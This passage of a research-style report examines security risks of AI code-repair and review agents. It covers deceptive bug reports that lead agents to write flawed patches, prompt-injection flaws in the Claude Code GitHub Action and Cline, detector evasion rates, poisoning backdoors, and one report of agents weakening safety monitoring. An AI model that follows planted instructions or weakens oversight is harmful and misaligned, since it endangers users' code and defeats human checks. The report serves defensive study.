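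Another option, renamed Autofix in October, has the agent keep fixing a pull request until the tests pass and it has addressed the review comments. Customers have to turn on the merging rules, and CodeRabbit has not published how many do.

### Kudelski's other findings

Kudelski examined several AI developer tools, including CodeRabbit. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that the work began with a review tool that Kudelski's developers were using. Amiet and his colleague Nathan Hamiel presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

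The number of tools they tested is uncertain. Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future* (2025), a summary of the talk, reports over a dozen, with vulnerabilities in every one. According to an "AI review" on the same page, each tool also let the researchers run their own code. Hamiel (2025), in *Hack To The Future Slides And Content*, confirms that they found vulnerabilities in such tools but gives no total. Even if the summary is right, the result is weak evidence of how common serious flaws are across the industry, because researchers looking for flaws don't choose tools at random. Amiet wrote that some other vendors never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

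Kudelski's other detailed case is Qodo Merge Pro, an AI reviewer with more than 15,000 installations and write access to customers' code. Amiet (2026) reports in *How We Exploited Qodo* that he obtained a key with full control of a Qodo cloud account in April 2025. As with CodeRabbit, the weakness was in conventional software, this time a library that handles settings. Qodo released a fix the next day but did not replace the key. In September, Amiet found a second flaw and obtained the same key, which still worked. By October, Qodo had fixed both flaws and replaced the key.

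Qodo said that the key belonged to a development account with no customer data. Amiet replied that some systems and secrets in the account had "prod", short for production, in their names, and Qodo answered that the names were mistakes. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but customers were in danger either way, because the second flaw also let Amiet run code on the production server that handled their repositories. He concluded that an attacker there could have changed customers' code without using the cloud key.

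## Repair agents misled by what they read

An attacker can misuse a repair agent without stealing a key like CodeRabbit's. Many of these agents work from bug reports, which anyone with a free account can file on most public projects. In three experiments published since September 2025, researchers wrote deceptive reports and often got agents to add security flaws to the code they were repairing. The researchers tested agents that fix bugs of every kind, but security-patching agents that take reports from the public have the same weakness.

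### Why a bug report works as an instruction

A bug report describes what a program does wrong and what it should do instead. A repair agent uses the description of the fault as evidence and the desired behaviour as its goal, so someone who lies about the desired behaviour can change what the agent tries to do. If someone reports that a program wrongly rejects certain files, the agent may remove the check that rejects them, even if the check was there to stop an attack and a maintainer might have remembered that.

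A deceptive bug report can look like an ordinary request, which makes it hard to filter. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tried several ready-made filters for prompt injection and malicious text on 51 deceptive reports. The best filter, IBM's Granite Guardian, flagged five, and Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none.

Deceptive bug reports are also cheap to produce. Przymus and colleagues spent about 0.03 US cents generating each one, while running the repair agent on it cost 87 cents on average. They argue that a bug report gets less scrutiny than a stranger's pull request, and that an attacker could send reports to many projects at once.

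### Getting an agent to write a harmful patch

Przymus and colleagues first released their results in September 2025. They worked on private copies of five Python projects, including the web frameworks Django and Flask, and gave their reports to SWE-agent, a research agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent wrote a patch for each of the 51 reports, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

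Thirteen of those 46 only wasted effort, for example through pointless changes that somebody would have to review. The other 33 weakened security, out of 38 reports written to do so. In 13 of those 33 cases, the agent undid a repair the maintainers had made, which reopened the vulnerability.

A security researcher and a penetration tester judged the patches by reading them. This provides good evidence when a patch restores a known vulnerability, but weaker evidence for the ten patches that could leak secrets from a build pipeline, because the damage would depend on how well the project had isolated its pipeline.

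The reports in this experiment didn't have to describe a real bug, and 11 of the 38 patches from security attacks failed the project's tests. An attacker would do better with a patch that fixes a bug. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) therefore started from 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of Python bugs with tests for checking repairs. They altered each report to get the agent to fix the bug and also add a flaw that stayed inactive during the tests. They tried this on three agents and five Claude and Gemini models.

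Up to 91% of the correct patches contained the flaw. But that figure comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced a correct patch for only 11% of the bugs, so the whole attack worked in about 10% of attempts. Multiplying the two rates for every combination of agent and model gives a range of 8% to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate because it was also among the best at fixing the bugs, which gave the attacker more working patches in which to hide a flaw.

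Chen and colleagues identified the flaws mostly with a code scanner and a check that the rest of the program used the added code. They also ran the patches with a few test inputs and triggered the flaw in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, or 4% to 25% of all attempts. They call the trigger rates a lower bound, since other inputs might have triggered the flaw in more patches.

They also adapted the method of Przymus and colleagues to their own test, where it succeeded in no more than 7% of attempts. The agents often added the harmful code without connecting it to anything, so it couldn't run. This result is compatible with the 46 out of 51, because the adapted attack had a different aim and a stricter standard of success, but it shows how much these percentages depend on what researchers count as harm.

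*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of the three experiments. Two of the researchers, Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray, had also worked on the 2025 experiment with 300 bugs. The team wrote five deceptive reports for each of 150 bugs, one per type of flaw, making 750 in total. They gave these to a small agent, mini-SWE-agent, running GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-R.

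On average, 51.7% of attempts produced a patch that fixed the bug, passed the tests and contained the intended flaw. Rates for the three models ranged from 48.5% to 54.0%. Agents fixed about as many bugs from the deceptive reports as from the honest ones, so a maintainer monitoring the fix rate would have noticed nothing unusual.

| | Przymus and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Trad and colleagues |
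|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 51 reports on five projects | 300 real bugs | 750 reports from 150 real bugs |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Three Claude and two Gemini models | GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R |
| Did success require fixing a real bug? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How they checked for harm | Two experts read the patches | A scanner, then some test inputs | Fixed rules, then running the code |
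| Success per attempt | 90% | 8% to 39% by scanner; 4% to 25% when run | 48.5% to 54.0% |

### How many deceptive reports and patches a detector catches

Trad and colleagues tested whether a project could catch the attack before or after the repair. Before the repair, language models judged the reports correctly 62.3% of the time, even with guidance on what to look for. After the repair, two code scanners averaged 39.4%, and language models that saw the patch and the scanners' findings averaged 55.4%.

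These figures are accuracies, the share of all decisions that were correct, and they don't show how many harmful patches would get through. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless items. This test used 750 harmful reports and 150 harmless ones, so a filter that rejected every report would have scored 83%, better than any of the detectors, but would have left the agent no reports to work on.

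A project needs to know what share of the harmful items a detector catches. It can estimate this from the accuracy and F1, a second published score that weighs correct detections against misses and false alarms. If *e* is the share of wrong decisions, the harmful items caught make up F1 × *e* ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)) of all items. For the reports, F1 was 70.9% and *e* was 37.7%, so the harmful reports caught made up 46% of all reports. Harmful reports were 83% of the total, so the models caught about 55% of them.

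The same calculation works for the patches, where there were roughly four harmful ones for each harmless one.

| What the detector examined | Accuracy | Harmful items caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Report only, judged by a language model | 62.3% | 55% |
| Patch only, checked by a scanner | 39.4% | 24% |
| Patch and scanner findings, judged by a language model | 55.4% | 45% |
| Report, patch and scanner findings, judged by a language model | 65.9% | 56% |

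Even the combined check missed about 44% of the harmful patches. Since 51.7% of the deceptive reports led to a harmful patch that passed the tests, about 23% of the deceptive reports would have led to a flaw that passed both the tests and the combined check. With the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that 23% falls to about 15%.

In a real project, most reports are honest, so accuracy would instead overstate how well the models detect deceptive ones. Suppose that 10 reports in 1,000 are deceptive. The models that judged reports wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless ones, so their accuracy would rise to about 98%, but they would still miss four or five of the ten deceptive reports and flag about 20 honest ones. Because false alarms are rare, a project could probably make such a detector stricter and catch more attacks, though people would have to check more honest reports by hand.

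Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases that the combined check had missed. In 359, the judge accepted the harmful part as an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it looked for an open statement of bad intent, which a competent attacker would leave out.

Przymus and colleagues got similar results with different tools. Their best filter, a general-purpose OpenAI model with a custom prompt, caught 24 of the 51 reports before the repair and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 ordinary ones. After the repair, the CodeQL scanner found nothing. GitHub's Copilot made some security-related comment on 30 of the patches, but a person would have had to open the comments, some hidden by default, and work out which mattered. All the filters and Copilot together caught 37 of the 51.

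### What the experiments assume

None of the three teams measured how often maintainers would accept the harmful patches. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges changes automatically once the tests pass, or that its reviewer is careless. The large open-source programmes let maintainers decide whether to merge. Przymus and colleagues thought a person who looked closely would stop most of their attacks, though they found the reopened vulnerabilities harder to spot. The success rates therefore measure how often harmful patches reach a reviewer, and the share that reaches users could be much lower.

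However, careless review is a realistic assumption for some projects. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers often approved some agent actions without close review. Projects that let an AI reviewer approve changes also rely partly on the kind of judgement that missed about half of the harmful patches here.

The experiments apply most directly to agents that start work whenever a member of the public files a report. CodeMender and Project Glasswing work from flaws that their makers' own systems find, so outsiders have less opportunity to give them instructions. However, a project's code can also contain misleading text.

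Trad and colleagues rewrote each report until it fooled a stand-in agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tried it on the other models. A determined attacker could do the same, so this is a fair test of a serious attack, but a less careful attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

Their check for harm was the strongest of the three, because they ran the patched code and watched for a harmless sign that the flaw had worked. But the flaws took their input from environment variables, settings that a program receives from the machine it runs on. An outsider usually can't change these, so many of the flaws would be useful only to an attacker who already had some access.

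All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and the evidence on whether newer models resist better is mixed. Trad and colleagues reran the 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues on three newer models, and it succeeded in only 19% to 26% of attempts, even though the agents fixed nearly all the bugs. In the original experiment, at least 71% of correct patches contained the flaw. The newer models may be harder to mislead, but Trad's team had to reconstruct most of the original reports, and the reconstructions may have been less persuasive.

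They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 206 reports that had fooled all three of their main models, and it wrote a harmful, working patch for 85.4% of them. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because such models follow instructions more closely. This test can't show that, because they chose only reports that had already fooled the other models. On those reports, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than the others. The result does show that a strong model from late 2025 was still easy to mislead with a well-made report.

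### The Claude Code GitHub Action and Cline

Two cases from 2026 show the same weakness in tools that many projects used. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude inside a project's build pipeline, where it can review code, sort bug reports and write changes. By default, it could change code, pull requests and pipeline files. It was supposed to run only when started by someone with write access to the repository, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in that check. An outsider could send text to the agent, trick it into revealing credentials, and use them to change the repository.

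The tool's own repository ran the same agent, so an attacker could have altered the tool and reached every project that used it, much as the attackers did with Trivy. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed the check four days later. Over the following months, Anthropic also removed secrets from the programs that the agent starts and made the agent ignore reports edited after it began work. Anthropic rated the severity of the problems 7.8 out of 10.

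RyotaK doesn't report any criminal use of the flaw in the check. But many projects copied one of Anthropic's example configurations that let anyone trigger the agent, and attackers exploited similar settings elsewhere.

From 21 December 2025, Cline's developers used an AI agent from Anthropic to sort incoming bug reports. The agent was not meant to repair code and had limited permissions on the repository, but it could run commands. According to adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, a misleading bug report could make the agent run an outsider's code. That code could tamper with stored files that Cline's release process later reused, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

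adnanthekhan reported this privately on 1 January, got no useful reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and set about replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed an unrelated open-source program called OpenClaw. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline says that the release contained no malicious code and that the attack never affected its extensions for code editors, which have millions of users.

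Cline released a clean version and cancelled the right token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline also changed how it publishes, so that the pipeline proves its identity for each release instead of relying on a long-lived token.

The attacker probably got in by misleading the agent. Wang and colleagues describe the case that way, and RyotaK lists it as a real attack on the same kind of setting. adnanthekhan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's stored files in late January and early February. He considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

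An outsider can also trick an agent into disclosing what it reads. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a report filed in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's agent reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. A patching agent that took public reports and could read unpublished findings might leak details of unrepaired flaws in the same way, even if it had no permission to change code.

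## Patches that pass tests but are wrong

Patching agents write bad patches even when nobody has tried to mislead them. A patch can pass the usual checks (the build, the replayed crash and the project's existing tests) and still leave the cause of the crash in place, miss another route to the same flaw, or break something that used to work.

### A small example

Suppose a theatre sells group tickets through a program with three parts. The first counts the seats in a booking and sets aside memory for that many tickets. The second prints the tickets, and the third emails them. The counting part mistakenly leaves out the free seat that the theatre gives to a wheelchair user's companion. A party of four that includes a companion therefore gets space for three tickets. When the printing part writes the fourth, it overflows the buffer and the program crashes.

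The crash report names the printing part, because the program was printing when it stopped. An agent might write any of these patches:

| Patch | Known crash | Overflow when emailing | Bookings with a companion | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop printing after the third ticket | Stops | Remains | One person gets no printed ticket | Pass |
| Refuse bookings with a companion | Stops | Stops | Refused | Pass |
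| Correct the count | Stops | Stops | Work | Pass |

All three patches pass because none of the existing tests includes a companion. Only the last patch is right, and it changes a part of the program that doesn't appear in the crash report.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. When a command has 15 or more inputs, the translator should pack them into a list, but in one situation it used the wrong limit and left them loose. The code that ran the instructions expected a list, so it read memory it shouldn't have. The maintainers corrected the limit, whereas an agent added a check where the program crashed. With the agent's patch, a similar command still caused the bad read. If the first loose input happened to be a list, it passed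 the check, and the program continued with the wrong data and no error message.

Agents probably make this mistake so often because the crash report is the clearest evidence they have. On an older set of 300 repair tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model stopped the known crash 97% of the time, and 81% of its patches changed a function that the crash report named. In the 92 tasks where the maintainers had made their repair elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a named function. Stopping rules may add to the problem, because an agent that finishes as soon as its patch passes the checks has no reason to look for a second route.

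### How often passing patches are wrong

Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, built one of the top three systems in an automatic-repair contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the group gave 63 crashes from the contest to ten combinations of agent and model. Each combination had up to three attempts per crash, and team members then read all 630 final patches.

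The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36. In an earlier test on the same crashes, Claude Code with a 2025 model correctly repaired 33, so agents have clearly improved. But between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, depending on the combination.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches. In 55, the agent had changed the program's normal behaviour. For instance, some agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function stop early, which skipped later work. In 38, the agent had treated the symptom rather than the cause, and in 28 it had added a check that was too weak or incomplete. Some patches had more than one fault. Many of these patches probably closed the security hole but broke a feature. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

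Reading patches by hand is slow. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, instead checked patches with the tests that maintainers had written alongside their own fixes. These tests usually use inputs close to the one that triggered the bug, and the agents were not supposed to see them. The study covered 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust.

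| Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they hardly separated good patches from bad ones. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash still failed the maintainers' new tests.

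A patch that fails such a test isn't always unsafe. In one of the bugs, a PHP function that builds a range of values crashed on an unusual mix of inputs. A defensive patch could stop the crash by rejecting such mixes with an error, but it would also reject a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP should accept. This would break a feature for users without helping an attacker.

Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. The claim seems too strong if criminals already know the crashing input, since blocking it at least forces them to find another. It is fairer when the project closes the report and stops investigating.

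Shen and colleagues found similar scores on harder tasks. They chose 213 flaws in C and C++ projects whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. On the older set of tasks, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the maintainers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had partly memorized the answers. They therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They also tested the patches with extra crashing inputs and compared the patched program's output on ordinary inputs with that of a correctly repaired copy.

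The best three of the 11 agents stopped more than 97% of the original crashes but correctly repaired only 57% to 59% of the flaws. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased the best agent's rate of correct repairs only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches accepted as correct had left part of the cause in place. The figures describe unusually hard repairs, so they probably understate how well agents handle everyday ones. OpenAI, whose model powered the top two agents, partly funded the research.

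### How a test's design changes the score

An agent's score can change a lot even when the agent stays the same. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. In Go projects, showing the agent a short program that triggered the bug raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95% and the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests from 42% to 48%. The extra information mostly helped the agent stop crashes, which is easier than passing the maintainers' tests.

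Some tests also leave the answers where agents can find them. One agent searched the web and fetched the real fix within its first four actions. Another found an earlier fix in the project's history that it could copy almost line for line, as a sensible developer would also have done. A third could read a folder that contained the official patch.

Other design faults made agents look worse. In one case, an agent repaired a bug correctly and updated a test to match. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines, so the grading software couldn't install it and recorded a failure. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and that each of the five built for AI agents failed to address at least one known pitfall. A vendor's repair rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also explains what the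 agent could see and what counted as success.

### 1Password's FLAWED study

The most disputed figures come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". All three worked for 1Password, which sells a password manager.

The test was deliberately hard. It used six serious flaws made public between March and May 2026, in software including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the Exim mail server. Each official fix changed several files, functions or routes through the code. The flaws were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training.

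The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote patches in one go, revised them with the help of a checking tool, and explored freely, as three separate ways of working. The nine prompts for each flaw varied in style and accuracy, and some gave wrong advice. The models made 20 attempts at every combination, producing 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 of these because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

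1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw without wrongly changing the program | 26.0% |
| Repaired the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of attempts to succeed fully. The rate was 31% with only correct advice and 15% with wrong advice.

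More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked a route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a component that could run a user's text as code. The sound repair was to replace the component with a restricted one, but both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead. Someone might later find a way around that filter.

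### Trail of Bits' reply

In September, Trail of Bits published a rebuttal by Naik, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, so it has an interest in AI patching looking good. The FLAWED paper had also criticised one of Patch the Planet's patches, and Naik concedes that this criticism was correct.

Two of the prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong repair. The agent also could not build or run the program in the trials that produced 36% of the data, a restriction few developers would accept. Full success ranged from 3% on one flaw to 60% on another, so with only six flaws, a different choice could have produced a very different average.

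Trail of Bits then reanalysed the trials in which agents could run code and were not told to apply the wrong repair. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit that came with the flaw. A patch that doesn't block the exploit can't be correct, so 86% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches, and the true share could be far lower. In the theatre example, all three patches would count towards the 86%, including the two wrong ones. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the figure "far too generous" as a measure of full repair and notes that this is acknowledged in the rebuttal.

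Most of the gap between 26% and 86% probably comes from the two different definitions of success, because blocking one exploit is much easier than closing every route of attack without breaking the rest of the program. Bad advice explains only a little of the gap, since full success was only 31% even when all the advice was correct. Being unable to run the program may explain more than bad advice does.

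Errors in the grading mean the 26% could be too high or too low. 1Password had the two models grade the patches, and the models disagreed on 36.8% of them. People who checked a sample of the grades that models gave their own patches chose the same category in about two-thirds of cases. On ActiveMQ, a messaging program, 8% of the verdicts treated an intended change in behaviour as damage. On Chrome, the graders passed many patches that left a memory flaw in place.

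1Password has since written that the study's constraints may have limited the agents, and it updated the paper on 26 October. The study is still good evidence that agents working under poor conditions often fail on complicated flaws, but it can't show how often agents fail in general.

The figures from these tests measure different things:

| Result | What a patch had to do | Which flaws |
|---|---|---|
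| 1Password: 26.0% | Close all known routes without wrongly changing the program | Six complex flaws, with some wrong advice and some bans on testing |
| Trail of Bits: 86% | Block the supplied exploit | The same six, without those restrictions |
| Team Atlanta: 57% to 71% | Satisfy expert readers | 63 flaws from a contest |
| Shen and colleagues: 30% to 59% | Stop related crashes and keep normal behaviour | 213 flaws with a cause away from the crash |
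| Le and colleagues: 44% to 61% | Pass the maintainers' new tests | 112 past bugs |

All of these tests used models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Later models scored higher in both tests that compared generations, so newer models would probably do better.

### How often people get it wrong

An agent's failure rate is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a much angrier attack on the study, complains that 1Password didn't compare its 26% figure with anything. It adds that the study examined human repairs on only two codebases, and that the first human repair was faulty in both.

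Trail of Bits has better data from its consulting work, in which it reports flaws to clients and later checks their repairs. From 2024 to 2026, the first repair failed to resolve the problem in 283 of 2,265 cases (12.5%). The developers knew their own software, had a detailed report and expected a review, so people without those advantages may do worse. But the clients' flaws, unlike 1Password's, were not selected for difficulty, so the 12.5% can't be compared directly with the 53.9%.

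The patch that 1Password criticised, for the web server freenginx, shows that an agent and a maintainer can make the same mistake. The original flaw let the program discard code that it still needed. An agent, working under an engineer's direction, wrote a patch that kept the code for longer, but it left another route to the flaw open and caused a new crash when a request timed out early. The maintainer rejected that patch and wrote a separate one, which closed every route but caused the same new crash.

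Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared people and models on the same tasks, but counted only new vulnerabilities. They examined patches for more than 20,000 ordinary bug reports from Python projects, with no attacker involved. Meta's Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the human developers introduced 12. On a smaller set, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers introduced two.

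The first comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the human patches were final versions that projects had already accepted, while nobody had reviewed the model's. Llama also had to write out whole files, which may have given it more chances to make mistakes. Even so, 135 vulnerabilities in about 21,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.6%. Incomplete repairs look far more common than patches that add a new vulnerability, at least for ordinary bugs.

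By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests from the Patch the Planet programme and merged 126. Of the merged pull requests, 33 had a security-related revision during review. Some revisions only extended the protection, while others corrected the fix. Engineers at Trail of Bits had checked all of these patches before the maintainers' review, so a project that merged an agent's work automatically would miss both rounds of correction.

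### When one model patches many codebases

People in different projects mostly make unrelated mistakes, but one model may repeat the same mistake wherever it works. Suppose a model repairs similar flaws in 100 projects and has a one-in-eight chance of getting each patch wrong, the rate Trail of Bits found for its clients. If its mistakes are unrelated, about 12 projects will have a bad patch, each with its own fault. If its mistakes are completely shared, there is a seven-in-eight chance that every project is fine and a one-in-eight chance that all 100 have the same hole.

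The average number of bad patches is the same in both cases. But with shared errors, an attacker who finds the hole in one project can use it against the other 99. Real patching falls between these extremes because most flaws differ between projects. A model is more likely to repeat an approach, such as adding a check where the program crashed, than to write an identical patch.

There is good evidence that agents using different companies' models make similar mistakes. Shen and colleagues looked at patches that stopped the original crash but failed their stricter evaluation. Incomplete checks near the crash accounted for roughly half of these patches from each agent: 41 of 81 from Codex with an OpenAI model, 47 of 87 from Claude Code with an Anthropic model, and 39 of 72 from an agent with a Google model.

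The agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. The best agent failed on 87 of the 213, and all ten others failed on 67 of those. At their individual failure rates, all 11 agents would be expected to fail together on less than one task if their failures were unrelated. Some flaws are harder than others, which could explain much of the overlap. The agents may also have failed on the same task for different reasons.

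Team Atlanta gives examples of many agents making the same mistake. In a network-analysis program, many agents used a length from the incoming data to decide how much memory to handle, even though an attacker could set that length to anything. In a variant of a well-known flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents limited the feature to a list of approved connection types, but the correct fix was to turn the feature off.

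The FLAWED study contains the largest known case of models repeating the same error. The official Linux repair had a counting error, and 248 of the models' patches had it too. The automatic grader detected it in only 24 of them. Models prone to the same errors may therefore be poor at checking each other, which matters for projects that let an AI reviewer approve an agent's patch. But the grader used the official repair as its standard, so it may instead have accepted the error because it appeared there. And since the Linux maintainers made the error first, the code may be easy for anyone to get wrong.

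Models don't share all their errors. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from several agents, its choices usually matched or beat the best single agent on the harder flaws, so some agents must have been right where the best one was wrong. A mistake repeated across many patches is also easier to clean up than many different mistakes, because once somebody recognises it, the vendor can search for it in every patch the model has written.

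### Planted faults and biased models

Shared habits have been demonstrated. A more serious concern is that a model could have a fault that appears only in certain circumstances, either because someone planted it or by accident in training. The evidence for this comes from tasks other than code repair.

Models learn partly from text and code on the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish poisoned examples that teach a model to write a particular weakness whenever a certain name or phrase appears. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Teaching a strong coding model to insert a subtle security flaw would probably be much harder.

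CrowdStrike found in 2025 that irrelevant political terms in prompts made code from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, less secure. This shows a bias in a model that people could use, but doesn't prove that anyone intended it. The finding concerns new code. Irrelevant words might also affect a patching agent's repairs, since the agent reads project names, comments and documentation, but this has not been tested. Such a bias would be hard to notice from a single patch because the flaw would look like an ordinary mistake. Detecting it would require comparing many patches produced from inputs that differed only in the irrelevant words.

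An agent can also reduce security without writing a bad patch. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### Whether a deployed agent has shown a hidden fault

The most direct evidence on patches already in use covers only one programme, Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits reviewed about 33,500 later changes to the projects it had worked on. When a change touched a file the programme had patched, the company checked whether the change fixed a problem the patch had caused. Agents tried to demonstrate each suspected problem, and other agents and engineers then challenged the findings.

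The search found at least ten functional bugs, four bugs in building, testing or releasing programs, and one performance bug. None was an exploitable vulnerability, but some were close to security functions. In go-jose, a library for encrypted messages, a patch that fixed one crash exposed an older gap in checking, so the library could accept a message whose key was the wrong length for its stated type of encryption. A later change added the missing check.

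These are ordinary mistakes, with no sign that anyone planted them. The result is reassuring about known problems, but the method could find mainly faults that someone had already noticed and corrected. A hidden fault would probably have gone uncorrected, and the oldest of these patches had been in use for only about three months.

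## How patching agents compare with other targets

Besides patching agents, attackers can seize build systems, maintainers' accounts and code-hosting sites. A patching agent is the most valuable target only if an attacker would gain more from it than from any of these.

Five measures help compare patching agents with other targets: the target's reach, the permissions an attacker would gain, how fast a change would spread to users, how likely the change would be to go unnoticed, and how hard it would be to remove.

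In September, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar list for judging whether defenders should automate a task. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives its criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability matters when the risk is an agent's own mistakes, but it hardly matters once someone has stolen the agent's key.

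### SolarWinds and its build system

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Attackers whom the US has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into its systems in 2019 or earlier. They used a program that inserted malicious code into Orion, the company's monitoring product, while the automated build system was assembling it. SolarWinds found that they never changed its source code, so reading every line in the repository would not have revealed the attack.

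SecurityWeek reports that in October 2019 the attackers began testing whether they could alter Orion, but they sent out malicious updates only between March and June 2020. They spied on victims for almost nine months before anyone noticed, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*.

About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a malicious update. The company later estimated in a filing that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.6%, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The update's reach gave the attackers a wide choice of victims.

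### XZ Utils and a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. An account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2022 and became a co-maintainer in 2023, with permission to change the main code directly.

On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had put a backdoor in the xz project's repository and release files. The backdoor threatened ssh, the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins. Over several weeks, Freund had noticed that logins on a development version of Debian, a Linux system, were using too much processor time. The backdoor was in the official project, which also supplied other systems, though Freund had first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy.

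Part of the backdoor existed only in the release files, so checking the repository alone would have missed that part. The backdoor was discovered because some logins were slow. The attacker had spent roughly two years earning trust, and the account had contributed about 48,000 lines of code as co-maintainer, so removing the backdoor left the question of what else the account had changed.

### tj-actions and a shared pipeline component

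Build pipelines use the component tj-actions/changed-files to identify changed files. More than 23,000 GitHub repositories used it, according to *Critical GitHub Attack* (Schneier, 2025). From about 16:00 UTC on 14 March 2025, an altered version copied pipelines' secrets into their logs, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because its monitoring tool flagged an unexpected network connection. By 23:00 that day, it had found that most versions of the component were compromised, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. The attacker had used a credential from the project's automated account. CISA (2025) thinks an attack on another pipeline component, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made this one possible.

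A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes an estimate that only 218 repositories exposed secrets. This is weak evidence, but if the estimate is right, the attack affected about 1% of the repositories it could have reached.

### Code hosts and package registries

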